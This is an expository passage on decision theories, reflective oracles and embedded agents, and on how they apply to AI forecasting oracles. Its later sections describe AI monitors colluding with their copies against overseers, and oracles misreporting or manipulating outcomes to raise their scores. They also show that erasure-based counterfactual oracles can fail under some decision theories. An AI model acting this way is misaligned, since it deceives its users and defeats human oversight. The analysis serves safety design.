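A CDT agent assigns some probability p to its twin cooperating and holds it fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Its twin reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

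MacDermott and colleagues describe the players as programs with identical source code, which compiles into the same decision rule for both. An updateless agent's behavior depends on what it means to intervene on that rule.

Intervening on the agent's decision rule could mean changing the result of compiling the code on the agent's own machine. The source code is then a common cause of the agent's rule and its twin's rule, and the intervention cuts the arrow from the code to the agent's rule. The twin's rule doesn't change, so updateless CDT defects. Evaluating rules instead of actions doesn't help here, because no directed path leads from the agent's rule to the twin's.

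Intervening on the agent's rule R could also mean changing how the code compiles wherever it runs. An arrow then leads from the agent's rule to its twin's, and the payoff is 2 after do(R = cooperate) and 1 after do(R = defect). FDT uses this reading. MacDermott and colleagues call the graph "logical-causal" because the intervention is on an abstract variable and no physical signal passes between the players.

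Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both outputs "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, since buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

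The opponent need not be an exact copy. If it matches the agent's move with probability m, whichever move that is, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m. Cooperation is better whenever m exceeds 75%. For example, if m is 80%, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4.

Soares and Fallenstein also use the twin case to show that a CDT agent would not repair itself. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent reprogram itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. Just after the copying, the agent has the same preferences, but CDT recommends leaving the program alone because changing one copy no longer causes a change in the other.

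A blackmailer could exploit this. In their example, a researcher can release a virus that would cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher can predict the agent's choice from its code and will release the virus only if the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An updateless CDT agent refuses if the prediction depends on its present rule, so the researcher does not release the virus.

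But suppose the researcher studied the agent's original source code, which the agent has since had a chance to modify. The agent's current rule then has no causal effect on the prediction, so updateless CDT recommends paying. FDT still recommends refusing, because the original program and the current agent would reach the same conclusion.

### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues arrange the theories in a grid. One axis is whether a theory conditions, intervenes in a causal graph, or intervenes in a logical-causal graph. The other is whether it evaluates actions given the observations or decision rules without them.

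| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: E[U given D, O] | CDT: E[U given do(D), O] | Updateful FDT: E[U given do(D), O] |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: E[U given R] | Updateless CDT: E[U given do(R)] | FDT: E[U given do(R)] |

The causal and functional formulas look the same but refer to different graphs. The grid simplifies an earlier scheme of eight combinations by Scott Garrabrant, from *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). Garrabrant treated whether an agent controls a physical action or the output of an algorithm as a separate question. MacDermott and colleagues think this question makes no difference to evidential theories, since evidence about what you do here is also evidence about what agents like you do in situations like this.

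| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, million visible | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The results for updateless EDT follow from which paths stay open. Updateless EDT conditions on the rule R but never on F, so the path through M and F stays open in both versions of Newcomb's problem. In the twin case, the fork from the source code to the two rules also stays open, so a cooperative rule is evidence that the twin is cooperative too.

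Updateful FDT needs a graph with the arrow between rule and decision reversed, because on this view choosing an action logically determines the rule. In Newcomb's problem the path runs D → R → M → F → U, which favours taking one box. In the transparent version, seeing the million blocks this path at F, so the theory recommends taking both. No observation blocks the corresponding path to the twin.

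Updateful and updateless theories give different answers in the transparent problem. In the twin case, the disagreement is between the causal theories and the other four, and being updateless makes no difference because neither player observes anything before choosing.

### How to measure a logical intervention

To use one of these theories, an agent needs the probabilities in the theory's formula. For EDT, it can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, did and received. For CDT, it needs a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns the actions, so that the predictor can't foresee them. For updateless CDT, it needs the same trial, but with decision rules randomly assigned instead of actions, before the predictor makes its forecast.

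No comparable procedure exists for FDT. The experimenter would have to change what a function outputs everywhere it is computed, including inside the predictor, while leaving everything else alone. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem", meaning that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they supply the graph themselves in their worked examples.

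Part of the difficulty affects CDT as well. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT requires a graph in which the agent's action is a single, atomic node. In an accurate description of the world, the action arises from many transistors or neurons, and it may be hard to draw a boundary around it if the agent runs on several machines. Using a single node can also leave out things that matter to the choice. For example, a computer might overheat, and some actions take more computation than others. A graph with one action node in place of the transistors may be unable to represent the risk of overheating from the computation used to decide.

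Treating the decision rule as a single node is harder still, because whoever draws the graph has to recognise the same algorithm wherever it occurs, even if one copy is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. The graph also has to show how much a change in the rule would change programs that only resemble the agent's or contain a rough model of it.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a method that needs no graph. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some policy would lead to each one. The proof search also has to identify all the copies of the agent in its environment. This works in the blackmail case, but it goes wrong for a program that always outputs "Low". One can prove that the program never outputs "Medium". Anything follows from a false assumption, so one can also prove that outputting "Medium" would lead to the best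 possible outcome. The method may then select "Medium" as the best policy for no good reason.

This is an instance of a general problem with counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow if something impossible were true. If a function returns "two boxes" for a given input, it is as impossible for it to return "one box" as it is for 6288 + 1048 to equal 7337. Kocurek, who favours CDT himself, argues that most human agents can avoid the problem because they don't know exactly which algorithm they run. For them, "if my algorithm recommended one box" can mean "if I had an algorithm that recommended one box", which is possible. An AI system that has read its own source code may not be able to avoid the problem this way. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even then, but he offers no complete method for assigning the probabilities.

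MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The calculator computes a different function from ours if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". The physical process is the same either way, so whether the predictor is running your algorithm may depend on how somebody chooses to interpret that process.

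He also points out that many predictors don't model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they came from. Neal's predictor works this way. In such cases no arrow leads from your decision rule to the forecast, and on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. A defender could accept that, but MacAskill thinks it would remove much of the motivation for the theory, since the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

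### Updateless EDT as a substitute

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems. Updateless EDT conditions on the decision rule without intervening on anything, so it needs only observational data. DiGiovanni similarly argues in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* that the intuition that exact copies should cooperate doesn't show that an agent controls an abstract algorithm, because EDT with ordinary physical variables also recommends cooperation.

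Another of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail problems shows what updateless EDT gains over ordinary EDT. An AI agent that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

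Once the message arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one. An EDT agent therefore pays $100 million to avoid the bad news, although the payment has no effect on the scandal. Updateless EDT compares the expected losses from the two rules before any message arrives:

- Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.
- Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

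It therefore recommends refusing, as FDT does, without any logical intervention.

Choosing a decision rule requires data that are even harder to collect than the data for EDT. In the Transparent Newcomb problem, an observer who recorded only what people did when they saw the million would find that those who took both boxes left with $1,000 more than those who took one. To learn that the rule of taking both boxes averages $11,000, the observer would also have to know what the people who saw an empty box would have done if the million had been there. The observer might learn this by reading a program's code, but not by watching a person choose once.

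MacDermott and colleagues say that updateless EDT seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Neal's predictor makes this claim doubtful. In his set-up, a person's category is a common cause of the forecast and of their tendency to take one box, as in the smoking lesion, but someone could build it. For participants who don't know how their category affects the forecast, following a one-boxing rule is evidence of a favourable forecast, so updateless EDT can recommend taking one box where FDT, on MacAskill's reading, recommends taking both.

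## Agents that consult or contain a predictor of themselves

Suppose a contrarian agent asks an oracle whether the agent will output 0 or 1, then outputs the number the oracle didn't give. No definite answer is true. The Transparent Newcomb problem contained a similar cycle, which disappeared once the predictor forecast the agent's rule. Forecasting the rule doesn't help here, because the question is about the output itself.

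### An oracle that answers some questions at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can handle such agents. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" M may flip coins and may question the same oracle, even about itself. Assume that M is certain to stop and return 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and every fraction p from 0 to 1,

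- it always answers yes when M returns 1 with a probability above p;
- it always answers no when that probability is below p;
- it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

The oracle makes a fresh random draw each time a program asks.

The contrarian program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle may randomise its answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so x = 1/2.

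The oracle still gives definite answers to other questions about this program. For example, it always answers "yes" when asked whether the probability is above 40% and "no" when asked whether it is above 60%.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists resembles the argument for self-consistent answers. It starts with a candidate oracle, described by its probability of answering yes to each question, and a list of every program's probability of returning 1. It then recalculates each program's probability from that program's next step of computation, and each of the oracle's answers by comparing a program's probability with p. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this calculation.

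The correct answer jumps from no to yes as a program's probability passes p, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. But the definition allows any mixture of yes and no at p itself, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies instead. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version that handles infinitely many questions.

The answers are correct about the probabilities that hold before the random draw, so they are of limited use to human readers. The randomised forecasts for the firm that the government may rescue had the same drawback. They were almost right on average, but a lender who heard any one of them faced a very different risk.

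### Agents that choose by asking the oracle

An agent might try to choose an action by simulating what each one would lead to. If its world contains another agent that does the same, the two simulations can run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues have the agent ask a reflective oracle instead. Let W(a) be a program that returns the outcome of action a, which is 0 or 1, and let u be the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Define a program E that returns 1 with probability

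(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent always takes the better action. For example, suppose action 0 pays $20, which has utility 0.8, and action 1 pays $15, which has utility 0.6. E then returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

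W(a) describes what would happen if something replaced the agent's output with a, so these agents follow CDT. When several of them interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs could not both predict each other in this game, because whichever was about to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

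Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If two drivers have to choose the same side of the road, one oracle puts both on the left and another puts both on the right. The definition doesn't select between them, so the choice of oracle determines the outcome, just as the choice among self-consistent answers did.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Two copies of such an agent therefore defect, although each can find out how likely the other is to cooperate. Accurate mutual prediction isn't enough for cooperation, because W(a) replaces only one copy's output.

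### News from the future

A reflective oracle gives the probabilities of an agent's actions, but an agent might instead learn a definite fact about its own future. *Decision and foreknowledge* defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future, where the events it concerns caused the belief. Knowing that it will snow next winter doesn't count, because that belief comes from past winters. Foreknowledge needs an unusual source, such as a time traveller. Gallow calls the source an oracle, but "seer" avoids confusion with question-answering systems.

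In one of his cases, you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. A seer tells you that it will land tails. If you calculate with the coin's objective chance of landing heads, the bet's expected gain is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, whatever the seer said. Some versions of CDT therefore seem to recommend a bet that you know you will lose.

Gallow blames the way these versions work out what would happen if you acted differently. In his formula, the value of an action a is

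V(a) = sum over w of C(w) × [sum over w* of would(a, w, w*) × D(w*)].

C(w) is your present probability that w is the actual world, and D(w*) is how much you desire the world w*. The middle term is the probability that w* would result if you chose a in w. He places two constraints on it:

- *Strong Centering*: if you do choose a in w, then w itself is what would result from choosing a.
- *Causal Independence*: any fact that your choice doesn't affect stays as it is in w, whatever you choose.

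Strong Centering isn't enough to solve the coin problem. It makes the value of betting $25 minus $75 times your probability of betting, so under the formula, someone who is fairly sure of refusing the bet should still take it. Causal Independence solves the problem because the coin then lands tails whether or not you bet, which makes betting worth −$50.

A causal graph gives the same answer more directly. The coin affects the seer's message and the payoff, and no arrow leads from your bet to the coin. The CDT formula from the previous section, E[U given do(D = d), O = o], already conditions on the message, so it also gives −$50.

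The graph is less decisive when your own choice affects what the seer reports. For example, Santa has given you and your sister one present each, and one contains a toy and the other coal. You have a purely decorative sticker to put on one of them, and a seer tells you that the present you put it on contains the toy. The sticker's position and Santa's choice both cause the outcome, which is whether the stickered present contains the toy, and the outcome causes the seer's message. If the message also influenced your choice, the graph would contain a cycle.

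Suppose it doesn't. Let the toy be worth 1 to you, and suppose Santa was equally likely to give it to either of you. The answer then depends on the order of two steps:

- Condition on the message, then change the sticker. The message leaves two equally likely cases, and moving the sticker doesn't move the toy. Each choice is worth 0.5, as Gallow says.
- Put the sticker somewhere, then condition on the message. If it's on your present, the message implies that you have the toy, and if it's on your sister's, that she has. The choices are worth 1 and 0. Hitchcock's decision theory uses this order.

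The first calculation is the three-step counterfactual calculation used earlier to ask whether a bankrupt company would have failed without a warning. The second is the literal reading of E[U given do(D = d), O = o], because the message is downstream of the decision. The graph therefore shows the source of the disagreement, but not which calculation should guide a choice.

Gallow argues for the first by imagining an onlooker who can see inside the presents. Suppose your sister had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present. Whatever the onlooker saw inside, they would think the payment was a waste.

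The order of the steps also matters in two of his other cases. In the first, you must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and it wins you $90 on heads and loses you $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two thirds of the time and pays nothing either way. A seer says that the coin you flip will land tails. In the second, a pauper going into battle has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, but armour would cost his life savings, which he values a tenth as much as his life. A seer tells him that he will survive.

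| Case | Gallow's version of CDT | Hitchcock's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a fair coin | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sticker | Either present | Your own present |
| Two coins | Black if you think you're less than 25% likely to choose it, white if more | White |
| Armour | Buy if you think you're more than 20% likely to buy, don't if less | Don't buy |

In the two-coin case, if you are nearly certain you will flip one coin, the other looks better. If you flip the black coin, you lose $90, and flipping the white one would have been better. If you flip the white coin, the message was about that coin, so the black coin would still have had its usual chances and an expected gain of $30.

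Gallow accepts that CDT shouldn't give such unstable advice, but he argues that foreknowledge isn't the cause. In an older problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities you will visit and is waiting there. Once you expect to go to one, CDT recommends the other.

The $30 figure also assumes that each coin has its own random draw, which is natural for two physical coins. Suppose instead that a single draw between 0 and 1 determined both results, with each coin landing heads if the draw fell below its chance of heads. Then, given that the white coin landed tails, the black coin would have had an even chance of landing heads. Flipping the black coin would never be worth more than $0, and the advice would no longer change.

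The armour case counts against Hitchcock's theory more than the sticker case does, because armour affects survival. A pauper who buys it and survives probably survived because of it, so he can't assume he would have survived without it. Hitchcock could answer that, if the seer is never wrong, everyone who hears the message and keeps their savings survives. But such a seer could tell only a tenth of the people who go without armour that they will survive.

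An agent may also need to question the message. Suppose a seer says that your lungs will blacken, that only smoking could cause this, and that blackened lungs cause cancer. Stern thinks you should enjoy the cigarettes, since your lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow answers that deciding not to smoke would be evidence that the message was wrong, so you shouldn't assume the message is true while deciding.

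### Mistaking your own actions for evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as a large language model does with text. A model trained on records of experts at work can also control a system by predicting the next action and then carrying it out. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that this can produce delusions, in which the model wrongly treats its own actions as evidence about its task.

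In a made-up repair service, half of all broken pumps have a blocked filter and half have a worn bearing. The experts in the records could see which fault each pump had, but this information isn't available to the model. On each attempt, the experts cleaned the filter 90% of the time when it was blocked and 10% of the time when the bearing was worn. Cleaning fixes 80% of pumps with blocked filters and none with worn bearings.

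With a new pump, the model has no evidence about the fault, so it picks an action at random, such as cleaning the filter. Its record then includes "cleaned the filter". In the training data, these words meant that an expert had seen a blockage, so the model now assigns a 90% probability to a blockage, although nobody has inspected the pump.

| How the model treats its own action | Chance of a blockage after cleaning | After the pump fails to start | Chance that it cleans again |
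|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on it | 90% | 64% | 61% |
| Intervenes on it | 50% | 17% | 23% |

In the training data, an arrow runs from the fault to the expert's action. No such arrow leads to the model's own action, because the model couldn't see the fault. Intervening deletes the arrow, so cleaning leaves the chance of a blockage at 50%. The failed start still counts as evidence, because it really does depend on the fault:

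P(blocked given do(clean), no start) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

The Scientist AI treats its published answers as interventions for the same reason.

If the records had included what the experts saw, the fault would no longer be a hidden common cause, and conditioning would do no harm. *Shaking the foundations* notes that in many practical domains, self-delusion couldn't have a significant effect. Where it can, intervening requires the causal model. The paper's alternative is to train action predictions on what the expert would have done and observation predictions on what really happened.

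### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) nevertheless design agents that condition on their own actions. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about an environment that doesn't include itself, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole "universes". A universe λ assigns probabilities to complete histories, which include the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards.

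The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and predicts with the weighted average, ρ. This average supplies both a self-model, which predicts the agent's next action a from the history h, and an environment model, which predicts what the agent will observe after it acts. The agent updates the weights after its own actions as well as after its observations:

w(λ given h, a) = w(λ given h) × λ(a given h) / ρ(a given h).

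The agent's "embedded best response" is the policy with the highest expected reward under its environment model. Choosing this policy is a form of EDT, whereas a CDT agent would update its weights only on observations. Meulemans and colleagues choose EDT because it allows new kinds of cooperation and today's foundation models also estimate conditional probabilities.

Suppose an agent plays a one-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the twin case. It considers four universes and thinks that players built alike will probably make the same move.

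| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One player's move doesn't cause the other's in any of these universes. But if the agent cooperates, it rules out the bottom row, which leaves an 80% chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then the better choice, as it was against an opponent that matched the agent's move 80% of the time. A CDT agent with the same weights would keep the other player's chance of cooperating at 50%, and so would defect.

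The correlation measures what the paper calls functional similarity. For a universe λ made up of a policy π and an environment ν, the degree of similarity is log[w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))], where w is the weight. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.68 when both players cooperate and −1.32 when only the agent does. If the weights made policy and environment independent, every universe would score 0, and the agent would behave exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring universes with short descriptions always contains some correlation, because describing two similar agents takes less information than describing two different ones.

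Conditioning on its own action misled the repair model, but it doesn't have to mislead the embedded agent. The pump's fault doesn't cause the repair model's action, whereas a shared program causes the moves of both copies. Conditioning therefore misleads an agent whose hypotheses describe somebody else's behaviour, but it can be accurate for an agent whose hypotheses describe itself.

A convergence theorem makes this more precise. It assumes that the agent has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive weight to the true universe, including its own behaviour in it. It also assumes that every history has positive probability, because an agent can't condition on an action it is sure not to take. Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions about itself and everything else converge to the true probabilities in the long run, though it can still make mistakes early on.

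The full embedded best response plans over an infinite future without using the self-model. In a version that needs less computation, the agent looks one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. The self-model gradually learns that the agent keeps improving on its predicted behaviour. Under further assumptions, the agent's choices converge to those of the infinite planner.

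In the corresponding solution concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with the other agents' actions. Embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to account for their true similarities, and Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to it only under additional conditions.

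The additional conditions matter because experience doesn't correct beliefs about actions that an agent never takes. For example, two agents could keep cooperating because each believes that if it defected, the other would too. If neither ever defects, they won't find out whether they were alike.

A causal decision theorist would object even when the similarity is real. In another of Gallow's examples, an accurate predictor has put $100 in each of two boxes if it expected you to take the left one, and $10 in each if it expected you to take the right one. An agent that conditions on its choice would pay up to $90 to take the left box, and so would an embedded agent if the predictor works by running a copy of that agent. Anyone who could see inside the boxes would think the payment pointless, because both boxes hold the same amount.

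### Hypotheses that include the predictor

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when agents model one another. Suppose agent 1's hypotheses leave out the policy that agent 2 follows. Adding that policy changes agent 1's best response, which agent 2's hypotheses may not include. Adding this response to agent 2's hypotheses changes agent 2's best response, and so on. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains their best responses under those hypotheses, which is another fixed point.

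AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that gives weight to every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI itself, so its hypotheses exclude worlds that contain another AIXI. Earlier researchers used reflective oracles to construct a larger set of hypotheses that includes such worlds, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to embedded agents. They also prove the existence of a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that consult the predictor itself.

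Some of these programs may never return an answer. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the oracle can reassign the missing probability to the answer 0, to the answer 1 or at random, so every program still yields a complete forecast.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor can gain from belonging to its own hypothesis class. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which averages over computable hypotheses and favours short ones, can fail to learn this rule. With a reflective oracle, one can define a rival hypothesis that uses the rule for the repeated bits and the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. This rival is in the predictor's class, so its total advantage in logarithmic score can't exceed a limit set by the length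 of its description, and the predictor therefore has to learn the rule.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to real agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, which makes them at least distantly plausible as models of real reasoning. But the results about interacting agents assume that they all use the same oracle, which the paper describes as hard to justify. If the two drivers consulted different reflective oracles, one might keep to the left and the other to the right.

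## Which decision theory a trained system follows

Unlike the agents in the previous section, a trained system has no decision theory written into it. Training favours low loss on the training data, and several ways of choosing an answer can have the same loss there but lead to different behaviour later.

Suppose a developer trains an oracle on old records of firms that had no published forecasts. In these records, firms like the invented one have a 10% chance of failing whatever the oracle outputs. After deployment, lenders read the forecast p and the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.4p. The oracle could have learned any of three rules.

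| Rule | Answer in training | Answer after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Report the chance of failure if nobody publishes a forecast | 10% | 10% |
| Report a number that is still correct once announced | 10% | 33% |
| Report the number with the highest expected score | 10% | 0% |

All three rules have the same training loss, and more records of the same kind wouldn't change that. Rubi and Johannes describe this problem in a forum post. They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own answer when choosing it, and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. An oracle that follows the third rule is consequence-aware.

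The middle rule is harder to classify. An oracle might know that lenders will read some oracle's forecast but not recognise that oracle as itself. It would then try to predict the forecast, which depends on a further prediction of the forecast, and could arrive at 33% without aiming at any effect. If several answers were self-consistent, nobody could say in advance which one it would give. Rubi and Johannes suggest that, in the oracle's model of the world, its own forecast be replaced with that of a simpler forecaster. If the simpler forecaster always announced 10%, the oracle would report 24% without having to find a self-consistent answer.

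### A "lonely" causal decision theory

According to Rubi and Johannes, a consequence-blind oracle is one that follows a "lonely" CDT. CDT ignores what an answer is evidence for, such as the answers of the oracle's copies, but still counts the answer's effects, so an ordinary CDT oracle aiming for a high score would report 0 for the firm. A lonely CDT oracle also disregards its influence on other agents. Since its answer affects the world only through those agents, it counts none of the answer's effects.

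This works only if "agents" includes everything that can respond to an answer. In the earlier hospital example, a machine gave patients whichever treatment the oracle named. An oracle that disregarded only its human readers would still have a reason to influence those patients.

Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. They are more hopeful about partial versions. Training may well produce a myopic oracle, which considers only the accuracy of the answer it is giving. They also hope the oracle will follow causal decision theory (CDT), since outcomes in the training data don't depend on the answers. But they concede that a capable system with another decision theory would behave the same way on that data.

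They also give a reason to expect honest reports. An oracle that reports its estimate and one that maximises its score both need the estimate, but the maximiser must then work out which report would score best. This extra step never changes the answer in training, so training may favour the simpler system. Unlike a score-maximiser, an honest reporter would also have no preference among self-consistent answers. The argument is weaker for a system that has already learned to plan ahead in other tasks, because the extra step then adds little to what it already does.

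The training data also can't show what an oracle would do if it could influence which questions it is asked, or influence an outcome after forecasting it, because neither opportunity occurs in the data. An oracle that cared about its total accuracy over all future questions would want a rapid stream of easy ones, and one that wanted to minimise its total error would prefer not to be asked anything. After making a forecast, an oracle might try to make it come true.

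### Incentives under other decision theories

The graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive is a directed path from the decision through a variable to utility. The underlying definition depends on what would change if the agent chose differently while everything upstream of the decision stayed the same, which is how a CDT agent compares its options. MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier work on incentives analysed CDT agents, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives.

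In Newcomb's problem, no directed path leads from the choice to the forecast, so the criterion rules out an incentive to influence the forecast. But an agent that evaluates its decision rule gives up $1,000 because the rule affects the forecast. A modeller can represent this by treating the rule as the decision and tracing directed paths from it. Directed paths aren't enough for an EDT agent, because conditioning on the choice also gives information about the rule, and therefore about the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues suggest mechanised causal graphs for this kind of analysis but leave the analysis to later work.

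The decision theory a trained system follows matters for safety. Several proposals have AI systems monitor each other, in the hope that each will do best by exposing the others. But systems that cooperate with their copies in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma might instead collude against the people overseeing them.

### Two questions, one of them erased

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers nobody reads. Applying the definitions above to an invented case shows how its safety can depend on its decision theory. A bank asks the oracle twice, in different words, how likely the firm is to fail. A coin toss hides one of the answers, and lenders read the other. Let A₁ be the answer they read, A₂ the hidden answer, W the firm's fate, S₂ the score for A₂ and R the oracle's decision rule. The arrows are:

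- A₁ → W → S₂, because lenders react to A₁, and the score for A₂ depends on what happens to the firm;
- A₂ → S₂, because the score also depends on the hidden answer;
- R → A₁ and R → A₂, because the same rule produces both answers.

Suppose the oracle is myopic, so it optimizes each answer only for that answer's own score. It gets no score for A₁, whatever answer it gives. No path leads from A₂ through the firm's fate to S₂, so by the criterion the oracle has no incentive to influence the firm. But there is a path R → A₁ → W → S₂, so an oracle that evaluates its rule does have such an incentive.

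In the firm's example, a CDT oracle treats the published forecast r as fixed and reports 0.2 + 0.4r. It can't tell which of its answers lenders will read, so it gives the same answer both times. Then r = 0.2 + 0.4r, so both answers are 1/3, as for the two banks' oracles described earlier. The hidden answer has an expected quadratic loss of 0.222.

If an oracle chooses one rule for both answers, r will equal the oracle's own report, just as if people read every answer. The oracle therefore reports 0, which lowers the loss to 0.2. This brings back the misreporting that the erasure was meant to prevent.

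Of the six decision theories compared earlier, only CDT avoids this. An ordinary EDT oracle also reports 0, because it can infer its answer to one question from its answer to the other. Updateless CDT does the same if a single installed program gives both answers.

Rubi and Johannes argue more generally, and without a graph, that an oracle whose decision theory counts more than causal effects can lose the benefits of myopia. It might give an answer that would score worse if its other answers stayed fixed, because giving that answer is evidence that all its answers are helping one another. They also expect people to rephrase important questions and ask them again, which would let information about hidden answers leak into the world.

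Designers can respond by keeping the episodes independent, so that no published answer can affect an outcome used to score a hidden one. The rule can then influence a hidden answer's score only through that answer. As with the two banks, using a single draw to hide both answers or neither would bring both kinds of oracle back to 10%.

A shared draw withholds more answers at once, and someone has to decide which questions it should cover. For example, a published forecast about the firm's largest customer might also affect the firm. Recognising such links takes causal knowledge that the original erasure design didn't need. The draw would also have to cover other oracles with the same decision rule. Hiding answers can't help if lenders know the oracle well enough to guess them, because the oracle's decision rule then affects lenders even when no answer is published.

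### When the scorer's theory decides

A system's behaviour may reflect the decision theory of whoever scores it. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses an agent that chooses actions to maximise a score from an overseer, which could be a person or the reward function of a reinforcement learning system. The overseer can estimate an action's utility by conditioning on the action or by intervening on it, so the agent and the overseer each have a decision theory.

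Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one version, the overseer sees how much money the agent made before scoring it. The money alone determines the score, so the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. An EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

In the other version, somebody invests the money out of sight and the overseer sees only the agent's choice. An overseer that uses EDT scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An overseer that uses CDT always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. Each action causes a fixed score, so CDT and EDT agents both choose the action that the overseer's theory recommends.

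A CDT overseer therefore cannot both score the agent accurately and train the behaviour she wants. Once the agent has taken one box, she agrees that $900,000 is the best estimate of its earnings. But if she gives accurate scores, the agent will learn to take one box, which she considers the wrong choice.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the agent to follow the overseer's decision theory should have the overseer assign scores before it sees any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. For an oracle, comparing a forecast with the eventual outcome corresponds to the version where the overseer sees the money, so the oracle's own decision theory matters. Grading an answer before the outcome is known corresponds to the version where the overseer doesn't see the money. The analysis assumes that the agent already has a decision theory and a model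 of the world, so it doesn't cover how training produces either.

### Reinforcement learning with a predictor

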